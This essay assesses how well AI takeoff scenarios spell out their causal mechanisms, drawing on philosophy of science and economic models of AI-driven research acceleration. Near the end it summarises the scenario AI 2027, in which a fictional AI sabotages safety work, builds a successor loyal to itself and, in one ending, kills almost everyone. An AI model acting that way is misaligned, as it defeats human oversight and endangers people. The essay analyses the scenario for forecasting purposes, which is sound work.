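# How to judge whether an AI takeoff scenario states its causal mechanisms

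## What would it mean for a takeoff scenario to specify a mechanism?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human experts to AI that far surpasses them. People also use the word for the speed of that transition, and forecasts of its length range from a few months to more than a decade. A takeoff scenario describes one way the transition could happen.

Most of these scenarios rest on the idea that building AI is skilled work, mostly done at a keyboard, so an AI that can do the work can help build a better AI, which can help even more. Alan Turing wrote about this possibility in 1951, as did the statistician I. J. Good in 1966. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

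Part of the process has already begun. The AI company Anthropic reports that AI wrote only a few per cent of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues judge from preliminary evidence that an explosion could follow, but they list four things that could slow it down: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time.

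The short form of the argument, "AI speeds up AI research, so progress explodes," may well be right, but a reader cannot learn from it whether the explosion takes a month or thirty years, how it overcomes the frictions, or what a government could do to slow it.

### Stories, compute models and economic simulations

Narrative scenarios are stories that follow companies, governments and AI systems along a single path, often month by month. An early example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes it as one detailed timeline covering growing computing power, algorithmic breakthroughs and institutional incentives. Kokotajlo and four co-authors followed it with *AI 2027* in 2025. Stories are memorable and can include events that equations handle badly, such as a theft or an election. But a story can also place one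 event after another even if the first would not cause the second.

Builders of compute-centric takeoff models estimate how much computing power AI companies will have and how efficiently algorithms will use it, translate that into what AI can do, and include the AI's own contribution to further research. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, produces dates for milestones such as the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. It has 33 parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly or how fast one part of the model affects another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an alternative with 8 parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

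Economic growth simulations model how the whole economy turns workers, machines and ideas into goods and further ideas. They treat AI as a kind of machine that can do what workers do. Economists wrote the equations to study how research turns into growth, and builders of takeoff models borrow from them. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026), in work that Chan and colleagues summarise, give conditions under which automated research labour and economic output grow to infinity in finite time. This is a stricter, mathematical sense of "explosion" than years of progress in months. Nothing real grows to infinity, so the equations no longer describe the world beyond that point.

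### Predictions, explorations and recommendations

Stories and models can each serve as a forecast or a plan, so Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen (predictive), what can happen (exploratory), or how to reach a given target (normative). Not everyone accepts this scheme. Early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn would not have called a forecast a scenario, and one study can mix the types. The intended type still matters because it determines what readers can fairly demand of a scenario.

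A predictive scenario should give dates or probabilities, along with claims that readers can check before the end point arrives. The AI Futures Model is predictive in this sense. When the AI Futures Project revised it in December 2025, the forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later than in the model behind *AI 2027*. Readers could see the change because both versions gave dates.

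Scenarios that explore possibilities rather than predict outcomes should explain why they exclude some possibilities. The Centre for Future Generations states that its scenarios are not predictive. Its staff chose nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, and formed all 512 combinations. They discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten archetypes. Such a set is not flawed just because one of its scenarios fails to come true, but readers can expect reasons for the discards, since much of the causal content is there. For example, the Centre dropped every combination in which the rivalry between the United States and China escalates without automated AI research, based on the debatable causal claim that governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority without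 the gains from that research.

A normative scenario recommends a course of action, so if anything it needs more causal detail than a prediction does. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is subtitled *Plan A* because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Recommending this plan means claiming that it would cause the ten-year delay, and anyone who might carry it out needs to see how.

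### Five technical terms

Authors of all three kinds of work lean on the same small vocabulary.

- Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training, multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Ten times the computing power with algorithms three times as efficient makes thirty times the effective compute.
- A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a set success rate. An AI with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about four in five tasks that take a human expert two hours.
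- Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. At an uplift of 3, researchers finish a year's work in four months.
- Elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. If 1% more research labour makes software improve 1.4% faster, the elasticity is 1.4.
- A bottleneck is an input so hard to replace that its scarcity limits the whole process. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and only people can do the rest, the project gets at most ten times faster.

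To measure an AI's time horizon, METR times human experts on a set of tasks, fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to how long the tasks take humans, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) also stresses that the time horizon measures how much human labour the AI can replace, usually in far less time, and not how long the AI can work alone. A long horizon does not guarantee a large uplift, because researchers with a very able assistant may still spend their days waiting for experiments to finish. One argument for METR's simpler model is that even rough estimates of uplift narrow a forecast more than time horizons do.

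### Mechanisms, sketches and filler terms

A mechanism is the chain of causes by which one stated change produces the next. Philosophers of science have studied mechanisms mainly in biology. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define them as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. Entities are the things involved, and activities are what those things do. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules, which drift across a gap, bind to receptors and change the voltage of the receiving cell. Without the binding step, the description wouldn't explain why the voltage changes. If a mechanism is drawn as A → B → C, the arrows represent the activities that explain each change, and Machamer and colleagues call a missing arrow an explanatory gap. Activities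 also need an order, a rate and a duration.

This definition fits takeoff imperfectly. Machamer and colleagues limited their claims to neurobiology and molecular biology. By "regular" they meant that a mechanism works the same way nearly every time, whereas a takeoff would happen once, if at all. But the individual steps do recur. Companies keep training new models, and engineers use AI to write code every day. Philosophers also haven't agreed on a single definition of a mechanism, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, they have generally avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions. For judging scenarios, the useful part is the requirement to explain how each step causes the next.

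In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver calls an incomplete description of a mechanism a "mechanism sketch". A sketch is respectable as long as its author marks the gaps. The trouble comes from filler terms, verbs such as "activate", "encode" or "produce" that stand in for an activity nobody has identified. Once people forget that such a term was provisional, they have only an illusion of understanding. Writing about takeoff has its own filler terms, as when AI "accelerates" research, progress "takes off" or systems "recursively self-improve". These terms do no harm as labels for a process that the author goes on to describe.

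A mechanism can specify every step and still be wrong. In 1954 the biologist James Watson proposed a mechanism for how cells put amino acids in the right order to build a protein. He suggested that RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, had holes of different shapes, that each amino acid dropped into the hole that fitted it, and that neighbouring amino acids then bonded. The steps connected, and the idea agreed with the evidence of the day. Then biologists found that most RNA hardly varied between species whose DNA differed greatly, so the holes could not account for the different proteins. A diagram the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a year before Watson's had no step for ordering the amino acids, so no discovery about the ordering could have counted against it. Craver distinguishes how-possibly models, which are conjectures about parts that might produce a result, from how-actually models, which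 describe the parts that do. Takeoff scenarios can't yet be how-actually models, because takeoff has not happened.

### What else would change, and by how much?

Interventionist accounts of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, offer a way to check a causal claim. Roughly, A causes B if changing A would change B, provided the change affects B only through A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer. Its reading is correlated with storms, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring rain, because air pressure causes both. Giving patients a pill is not a clean intervention on the drug inside it if being given any pill would help them recover, because the pill then affects recovery by a route other than the drug.

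The test also applies to the size of an effect. The equation $Y = aX + U$, read as a causal claim, means that changing $X$ by some amount changes $Y$ by $a$ times that amount, where $U$ stands for all the other influences on $Y$. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, describes mechanisms as made of parts whose behaviour follows relationships that continue to hold under interventions of this kind. He adds that it must be possible in principle to change how one part behaves without changing how the others behave.

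AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and AI has also been improving fast. The coding may be causing the improvement, but growing computing power contributes to both, much as air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. The interventionist question is how many months later a company's next model would arrive if its researchers lost their AI assistants but kept their chips.

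Past data may not show what an intervention would do, because two sets of equations can fit every observed correlation and still give different predictions about the intervention. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a problem of this kind in the existing estimates for AI. Software and computing power improved together, so some of the gains that analysts credit to better software may have depended on having more chips.

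### Five levels of specification

Craver describes a continuum that runs from a bare sketch to an ideally complete description. Dividing it into five levels gives a rough scale for takeoff scenarios, though this division is a proposal, not an established classification. The easiest way to explain the levels is to rewrite "AI speeds up AI research, so progress explodes" at each one.

At level one, the author names a cause, as in "Progress in AI will explode because AI will do AI research." Someone who expects the explosion to come from many new chips would disagree, so the claim already rules something out. It also gives one answer to the interventionist question, which is that without AI in AI research there is no explosion. But "do research" and "explode" are still filler.

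Level two is a chain of causes: "AI systems write code and run experiments, which enlarges the effective research workforce. The larger workforce finds better algorithms and training data. These produce a better AI, which enlarges the workforce again." This is more or less the mechanism that Chan and colleagues describe, and a critic can now dispute a single link. For example, a critic can accept that AI enlarges the workforce but doubt that a larger workforce will find many more improvements if it has too few chips to test its ideas.

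Level three adds direction (whether each change raises or lowers the next quantity) and delay (how long that takes). "A better AI joins the research workforce almost at once. The larger workforce raises the rate of discovery, but every discovery makes the next one harder, which lowers it. Discoveries reach a new model only after a training run, which can take three months or more." If each generation needs a three-month run before the next can begin, companies can't get through ten generations in a year unless they find a way around the delay, such as repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. The author still can't determine at this level whether progress explodes, because one influence raises the rate of discovery, another lowers it, and their relative strength is unspecified.

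At level four the author writes equations with parameters: "Software quality $A$ improves at the rate $dA/dt = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$, where research labour $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, and progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$." Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly extra labour raises the pace, and $\beta$ measures how much harder further improvement becomes as software gets better. A condition that can hold or fail has replaced the word "explodes". But the equation, which Chan and colleagues take from the economics of innovation, assumes full automation and leaves out limits on computing power and data, as well as the three-month training run. Only diminishing returns remain of the four frictions, so an author can gain precision at level four while losing content that was present at level three.

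Level five requires estimates from data, as in "Historical evidence puts $\lambda$ at about 1.40 and $\beta$ at about 1.01, so after full automation the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half." Chan and colleagues get these values by averaging estimates that Ho and Whitfill made for three subfields of AI research. Acceleration requires the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ to exceed 1, and the 90% intervals for that ratio in the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three subfields, the data are therefore consistent with progress that fades. These estimates also measure research labour crudely, by counting the people who published papers in the subfield. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is a little odd too, since it implies that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, while the same paper lists duplicated effort among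 the reasons to expect diminishing returns.

The gap between levels four and five can be large. METR notes that one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Until someone estimates that parameter precisely, the equation allows very different futures.

However, a scenario needs more than numbers to reach a high level, and it reaches level five only if it also states the chain of causes. The length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and extending the trend suggests that AI will be able to handle research projects of several months by mid-2028. That forecast has a parameter and an estimate from data, but no causal arrows. Craver makes the same point about Ptolemy's astronomy, which gave the positions of the planets without explaining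 why they move. Nobody can work out from the AI trend line what would happen to the doubling time if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Few authors stay at one level throughout a scenario, so it makes more sense to grade each link than the whole. Suppose an author estimates the growth of computing power from good data and then writes that governments react too late. The first claim is at level five and the second is at level one, so a forecast that depends on how governments react is only as well specified as the second claim.

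## What does a takeoff mechanism look like when it is written out?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit statement of a takeoff mechanism so far. It presents AI progress as a graph in which each arrow is a causal claim with a number attached, and it lists the numbers that nobody has measured well. It is a good standard for judging other scenarios because any claim that AI will speed up AI research relies on some version of these arrows, even if they are left unstated.

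"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for AI helping to improve AI, but people use it for anything from a weak feedback effect to fully autonomous growth. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing. They use "intelligence explosion" only in its strict mathematical sense, growth to infinity in finite time.

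I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. In the economists' models, an explosion might not follow even if AI does all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas can grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

### The loop

The graph starts with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a company needs to reach a given level of capability. If new algorithms reach the same level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. On one simple measure, the training needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

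An arrow runs from algorithmic efficiency to capabilities, because better algorithms get a more capable model out of the same chips. Another runs from capabilities to the rate of algorithmic improvement, because a more capable model is more useful in research. The improvements add up to higher efficiency, which closes the loop:

efficiency → capabilities → rate of improvement → efficiency

Training compute and human research also raise capabilities, but the basic model holds both fixed to isolate the loop's effect.

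The algorithms people have already found also directly affect how easily they find the next one, without going through AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-feedback, and economists studied it long before AI. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1% larger stock of ideas raises the rate of discovery by well under 1%, so steady growth takes more and more researchers.

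### When the loop sustains itself

The strength of each arrow is an elasticity. Elasticities multiply along a path, since each link passes on only part of the change it receives (or amplifies it), and separate paths add up. Progress is self-sustaining when

$$\varepsilon_{\text{self}} + \varepsilon_{\text{discovery}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{self}}$ is the self-feedback elasticity, $\varepsilon_{\text{discovery}}$ is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when capabilities rise by 1%, and $\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$ is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

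The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage of current efficiency. If efficiency rises by 1% and discovery speeds up by 1%, the growth rate stays the same and progress is exponential. If discovery speeds up by less than 1%, the growth rate falls toward zero. If it speeds up by more than 1%, the growth rate rises.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that self-feedback is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up discovery by 0.8%. The sum is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so when efficiency doubles, discovery gets only about 1.7 times as fast. Progress continues, but each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% longer than the one before.

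Now suppose the AI is a better researcher, so that 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 1.4%, and nothing else changes. The sum is 0.4 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.1, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. An author who writes "AI accelerates AI research" could mean either case, because AI speeds up discovery in both.

Progress can still accelerate slowly after the sum passes 1. If the first doubling in the accelerating example takes six months, the pace of progress takes almost seven years to rise tenfold, and by then algorithms would have to be ten billion times more efficient. Their efficiency would probably hit some limit first. So a scenario in which the loop "becomes self-sustaining" still has to state how far above 1 the sum goes and how long it stays there.

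The condition also assumes no new chips or researchers. AI companies keep adding both, so faster progress at one of them is not enough to show that the loop sustains itself.

### Bottlenecks, narrow capabilities and growth spurts

The elasticities can change. If AI agents write code so quickly that research teams spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments, extra capability helps less. If the 1.4 in the invented example falls to 1.0, the sum drops to 0.9 and the acceleration ends. A shortage of human judgement or of computing power to run the agents could have the same effect.

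Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 new text will not appear on the internet fast enough to sustain even today's pace of AI progress. In mathematics and coding, companies get around this by having models generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This approach suits AI research fairly well because agents can test a change and see whether it worked, but it suits biology less because the feedback comes from slow experiments.

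A shortage of training compute would weaken the link from algorithms to capabilities. Some algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs, and in an extreme case Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms stop helping until the company gets more chips. They also doubt that algorithms must depend this much on large runs, because companies may have found ones that suit large runs as a result of paying for such runs, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different ones. Feedback through the wider economy, where AI revenue pays for more chips, could relieve some of these shortages, though more slowly.

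Algorithmic progress can also accelerate without much effect on the rest of the world. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms and so are part of the loop, from broad capabilities, which produce economic value and are not. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the sum must still exceed 1 after adding a term for how their response to better algorithms is changing. If each 1% gain in efficiency weakens that response by 0.2%, the invented sum of 1.1 falls to 0.9, and broad capabilities don't accelerate even though the algorithms do. A scenario that moves from faster AI research to new medicines or weapons therefore needs a causal link beyond the loop.

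Some accelerations would be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of a hundred cuts the total by about half, and further improvements to it save almost nothing. An algorithm may also be close to a natural limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts, and they expect them because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others.

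There is some evidence for this pattern from an experiment in which METR researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found easy improvements early on, but their returns fell much faster than the returns to human labour, and progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The experiment covered a single optimisation task, so it's hard to know how far the result generalises.

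### Putting numbers on the arrows

To calibrate the model, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into one quantity called research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three numbers:

$$\text{returns to research effort} \times \text{effort gained from capabilities} \times \text{capabilities gained from efficiency} > 1$$

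They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Judging by how scores have risen with training compute, making algorithms about 15% more efficient adds one point.

The returns to research effort measure how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in effort. Cunningham and colleagues set them at 1, because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. At returns of 1, a company whose algorithms have become 15% more efficient needs 15% more research effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate. That 15% gain in efficiency also raises capability by one index point, the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The loop therefore sustains itself only if one point of capability makes research at least 15% more productive.

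The best available estimate is that each point raises the uplift from AI by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. The estimate assumes that uplift rose from none to fourfold over those 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required a ten- or twelvefold uplift.

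The comparison is uncertain. Staff self-reported the fourfold uplift, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found an uplift of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Anthropic also published its survey with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift and the 16 points don't quite match. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may well add more per point than the early ones did.

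The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that it grows tenfold. At that rate the threshold would fall to about 7%, and an estimate of 9% would exceed it. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

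So the published estimates are compatible with either answer. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's main contribution is to show which number to argue about. Nobody has a good estimate of how much research effort a more capable model adds, so that arrow has an equation and a rough guess instead of the data-based estimate required by the five-level scale.

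AI companies already hold much of the missing information, and the paper includes a wish list of data they could publish.

| Quantity | What outsiders know | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3 to 10 times a year | Training compute of models released since 2024 |
| Growth in research staff | Total staff grows 2 to 3 times a year | Separate counts of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
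| Compute for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 | Spending by research area over time |
| Compute for running AI researchers | Almost nothing | Spending by research area over time |
| Research effort gained from a more capable model | Self-reported uplifts of 1.4 to 4 times | Randomised trials of what extra capability adds to productivity |
| Capabilities gained from better algorithms | About one index point for 15% more efficiency | Algorithmic efficiency measured at several training scales |

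Cunningham and colleagues also want to know what share of technical advances AI produces. A company could report most of these figures without revealing how its algorithms work.

### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues are more optimistic that the loop would sustain itself, largely because they consider a later stage, when AI has taken over all AI research. Whether the loop sustains itself then depends on the ratio of $\lambda$, which measures how much extra research labour adds to progress, to $\beta$, which measures how quickly further improvements get harder. They call this ratio the returns to research effort, or $r$, and their central estimates for the three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9.

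Under the same condition, the averages across the subfields, $\lambda$ = 1.40 and $\beta$ = 1.01, give self-feedback of 1 − 1.01 = −0.01 and a capability loop of 1.40. The sum is 1.39, well above the threshold, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before.

The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who are themselves sceptical of them. For language models, they counted papers on language processing, although the designers of those models also borrowed important ideas from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power, which gave an $r$ just under 1, close to the value Cunningham and colleagues use.

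Other errors make estimates of $r$ too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise $r$. Counting researchers also misses the effect of AI becoming smarter rather than more numerous, since an enormous number of mediocre researchers might never replace one brilliant one.

Ho and Whitfill's most important caveat is that an explosion driven by software alone multiplies AI researchers but not the computing power for their experiments. If the two inputs combine in the way economists commonly assume, and computing power accounts for two-thirds of research spending, the effective value of $r$ is only a third of the estimate. It falls from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

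### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

That penalty assumes a middle case between inputs that replace each other easily and inputs that don't. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can make up for scarce chips with more or better researchers, but if it is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually limits progress.

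In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this number from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over that period relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more of it per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

In the baseline specification, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute was associated with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee. This means the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so a limited supply of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

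Whitfill and Wu's alternative specification assumes that researchers need experiments, and that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's best model. Each experiment therefore needs more compute as models grow. With the same 27 observations, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The capability loop would then weaken towards nothing as AI researchers multiplied, and an explosion would require self-feedback to exceed 1 on its own. They find that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

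The data give little basis for choosing between the specifications, so one could easily pick whichever suits one's prior view. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute for every company. Under that assumption, every company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year. The alternative specification is meant to show how much the number of experiments matters, but that number doesn't vary in the data.

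The baseline also has problems. If it were correct, accounting for the size of the company's models shouldn't change the result, but it changes the result completely. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below the threshold of 1 instead of above it, although it is too close to 1 to be sure which side the true value is on.

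The crux is whether researchers can learn from small training runs what works in a huge one. Chan and colleagues consider this an open question. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, but some algorithms that help a lot at large scale do little at small scale. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues mention the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they'd make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

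### Efficiency and capability

Most of these models treat AI labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers equal one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd consequence that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks, all of which matter to the result. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research an AI gets done with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can do. If chips and staff stay fixed, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

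If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but the work still has to wait for humans to finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them and the number of AI researchers stays the same.

Each condition again requires a return above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by growth in research staff and gets 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths to estimate how quickly the human-only share of research shrinks, which gives a return of 3.45. AI therefore seems to be learning new tasks quickly enough, but the cost of running it is falling only just fast enough.

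When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. That figure reflects ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli says explicitly that it is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency gives the lower return in 80% of cases. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

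That rate is a weighted average of four estimates. Three put efficiency growth at roughly 2.5 to 3.2 times a year, but the fourth, which excludes gains that appear only in large training runs, puts it at about 1.1 times. The return would be about 1.4 with the highest estimate and about 0.1 with the lowest. The figure of 3.45 is also uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how common long research tasks are, which rests on only 15 tasks of more than four hours.

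The split changes how the parts of the mechanism combine. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, a strong link can make up for a weak one because the elasticities multiply. When they add a separate loop for the efficiency of running AI, it can cause acceleration even if the main loop is too weak to do so alone. In Tadepalli's model, whichever of capability and efficiency grows more slowly always determines the long-run outcome. Both models could be right for a while, since a bottleneck may take time to limit growth, but they imply different interventions. In Tadepalli's model, a policy that lowered the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent an explosion however fast capability grew, while slowing capability by the same amount would make no difference.

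Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two specifications. Tadepalli also assumes that humans always keep some tasks, and treats superhuman research judgement only as an efficiency gain. Some forecasters consider that judgement the main reason to expect an explosion.

### The missing delay

The acceleration condition accounts for three of Chan and colleagues' four frictions. Diminishing returns lower the self-feedback elasticity. Shortages of chips or data weaken the capability loop, as do tasks that AI can't do. The fourth friction, the time that research takes, is missing from the equations. In them, a better algorithm makes AI more capable at once, and the more capable AI immediately starts finding better algorithms.

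The delay from training runs matters for the forecast that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues start with software quality doubling in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 24% less time than the one before. The third doubling takes less time than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. The forecast therefore depends on companies getting around the delay, either by improving existing models or by making the runs much shorter, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go.

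Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the missing quantity the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the loop. If a generation always takes three months, there can be only four in a year, and no finite series of finite improvements adds up to infinity. Growth to infinity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. But progress can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time if each generation improves enough on the last.

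## How much mechanism do narrative scenarios state?

Anyone writing a month-by-month takeoff story has to decide how long each generation of AI takes to build, a delay that the equations for self-sustaining acceleration leave out. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the fictional company avoids most of this delay. It updates its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) every day, and by June 2027 it prefers near-continuous further training to new giant runs, though its next big system still needs about three weeks on a large share of its chips. These claims are specific enough for a critic to dispute, but other links in the story are much vaguer.

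The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* forwards from the present, asking what would happen next, period by period, until it reached an ending. The team then scrapped the draft and began again, many times. The web version gives predictive accuracy as the goal. A note from November 2025 adds that 2027 was the single most likely year in the team's forecasts for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that he thinks it is valuable to work through specific ones even if each is unlikely.

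### The plot of *AI 2027*

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In early 2026, OpenBrain's Agent-1 makes its algorithmic research 50% faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal its weights a month later. In March, Agent-3 automates coding. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but it has acquired goals that OpenBrain did not intend. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, a whistleblower leaks their memo, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

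In the race ending, the committee lets Agent-4 continue, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the trust of American officials. The American and Chinese AIs then agree on a joint successor, which kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the slowdown ending, researchers cut the links between copies of Agent-4, catch the copies contradicting one another, and replace them with models whose reasoning humans can read. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and stays under human control. In the race ending, it arrives only four months earlier, in December 2027. Nearly all the difference between extinction and survival comes from what the researchers do with the extra time.

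### From coding to superintelligence

The date for automated coding is based on the trend in AI time horizons, which doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024 and every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that if the trend keeps speeding up, by March 2027 AI could reach 80% reliability on software tasks that take a skilled human years. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* also allows for differences between test tasks and real work. Lifland revised it within weeks in response to feedback, which moved the dates noticeably but not greatly later.

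The story also describes what might keep the trend going. OpenBrain pays people about $4 billion a year to record themselves doing long tasks, and it makes two algorithmic breakthroughs. The first, "neuralese", lets a model pass its internal state back to itself instead of reasoning only in written words. A word fragment carries about 17 bits, and the internal state could carry over a thousand times more. The story also explains that companies hadn't adopted the idea by 2025 because it prevents a model from learning all the words of a sentence in parallel, which makes training inefficient.

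In the second breakthrough, OpenBrain uses a lot of compute to run many copies of a model with long thinking time, and keeps the best results. It then trains a new model to produce results of that quality with less compute, and repeats the process.

These are real mechanisms, but the scenario gives no estimate of how much either would lengthen time horizons. Its numbers come from the trend and aren't connected to the causes in the story, so if neuralese turned out not to work, a reader couldn't calculate how much later automated coding would arrive.

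The next link, from automated coding to faster research, has a number and a cause that explains it. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of algorithmic research about 100 times faster but the research as a whole only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret them and choose the next ones. They call the overall speedup a "progress multiplier". The story uses a slightly lower multiplier of 4.

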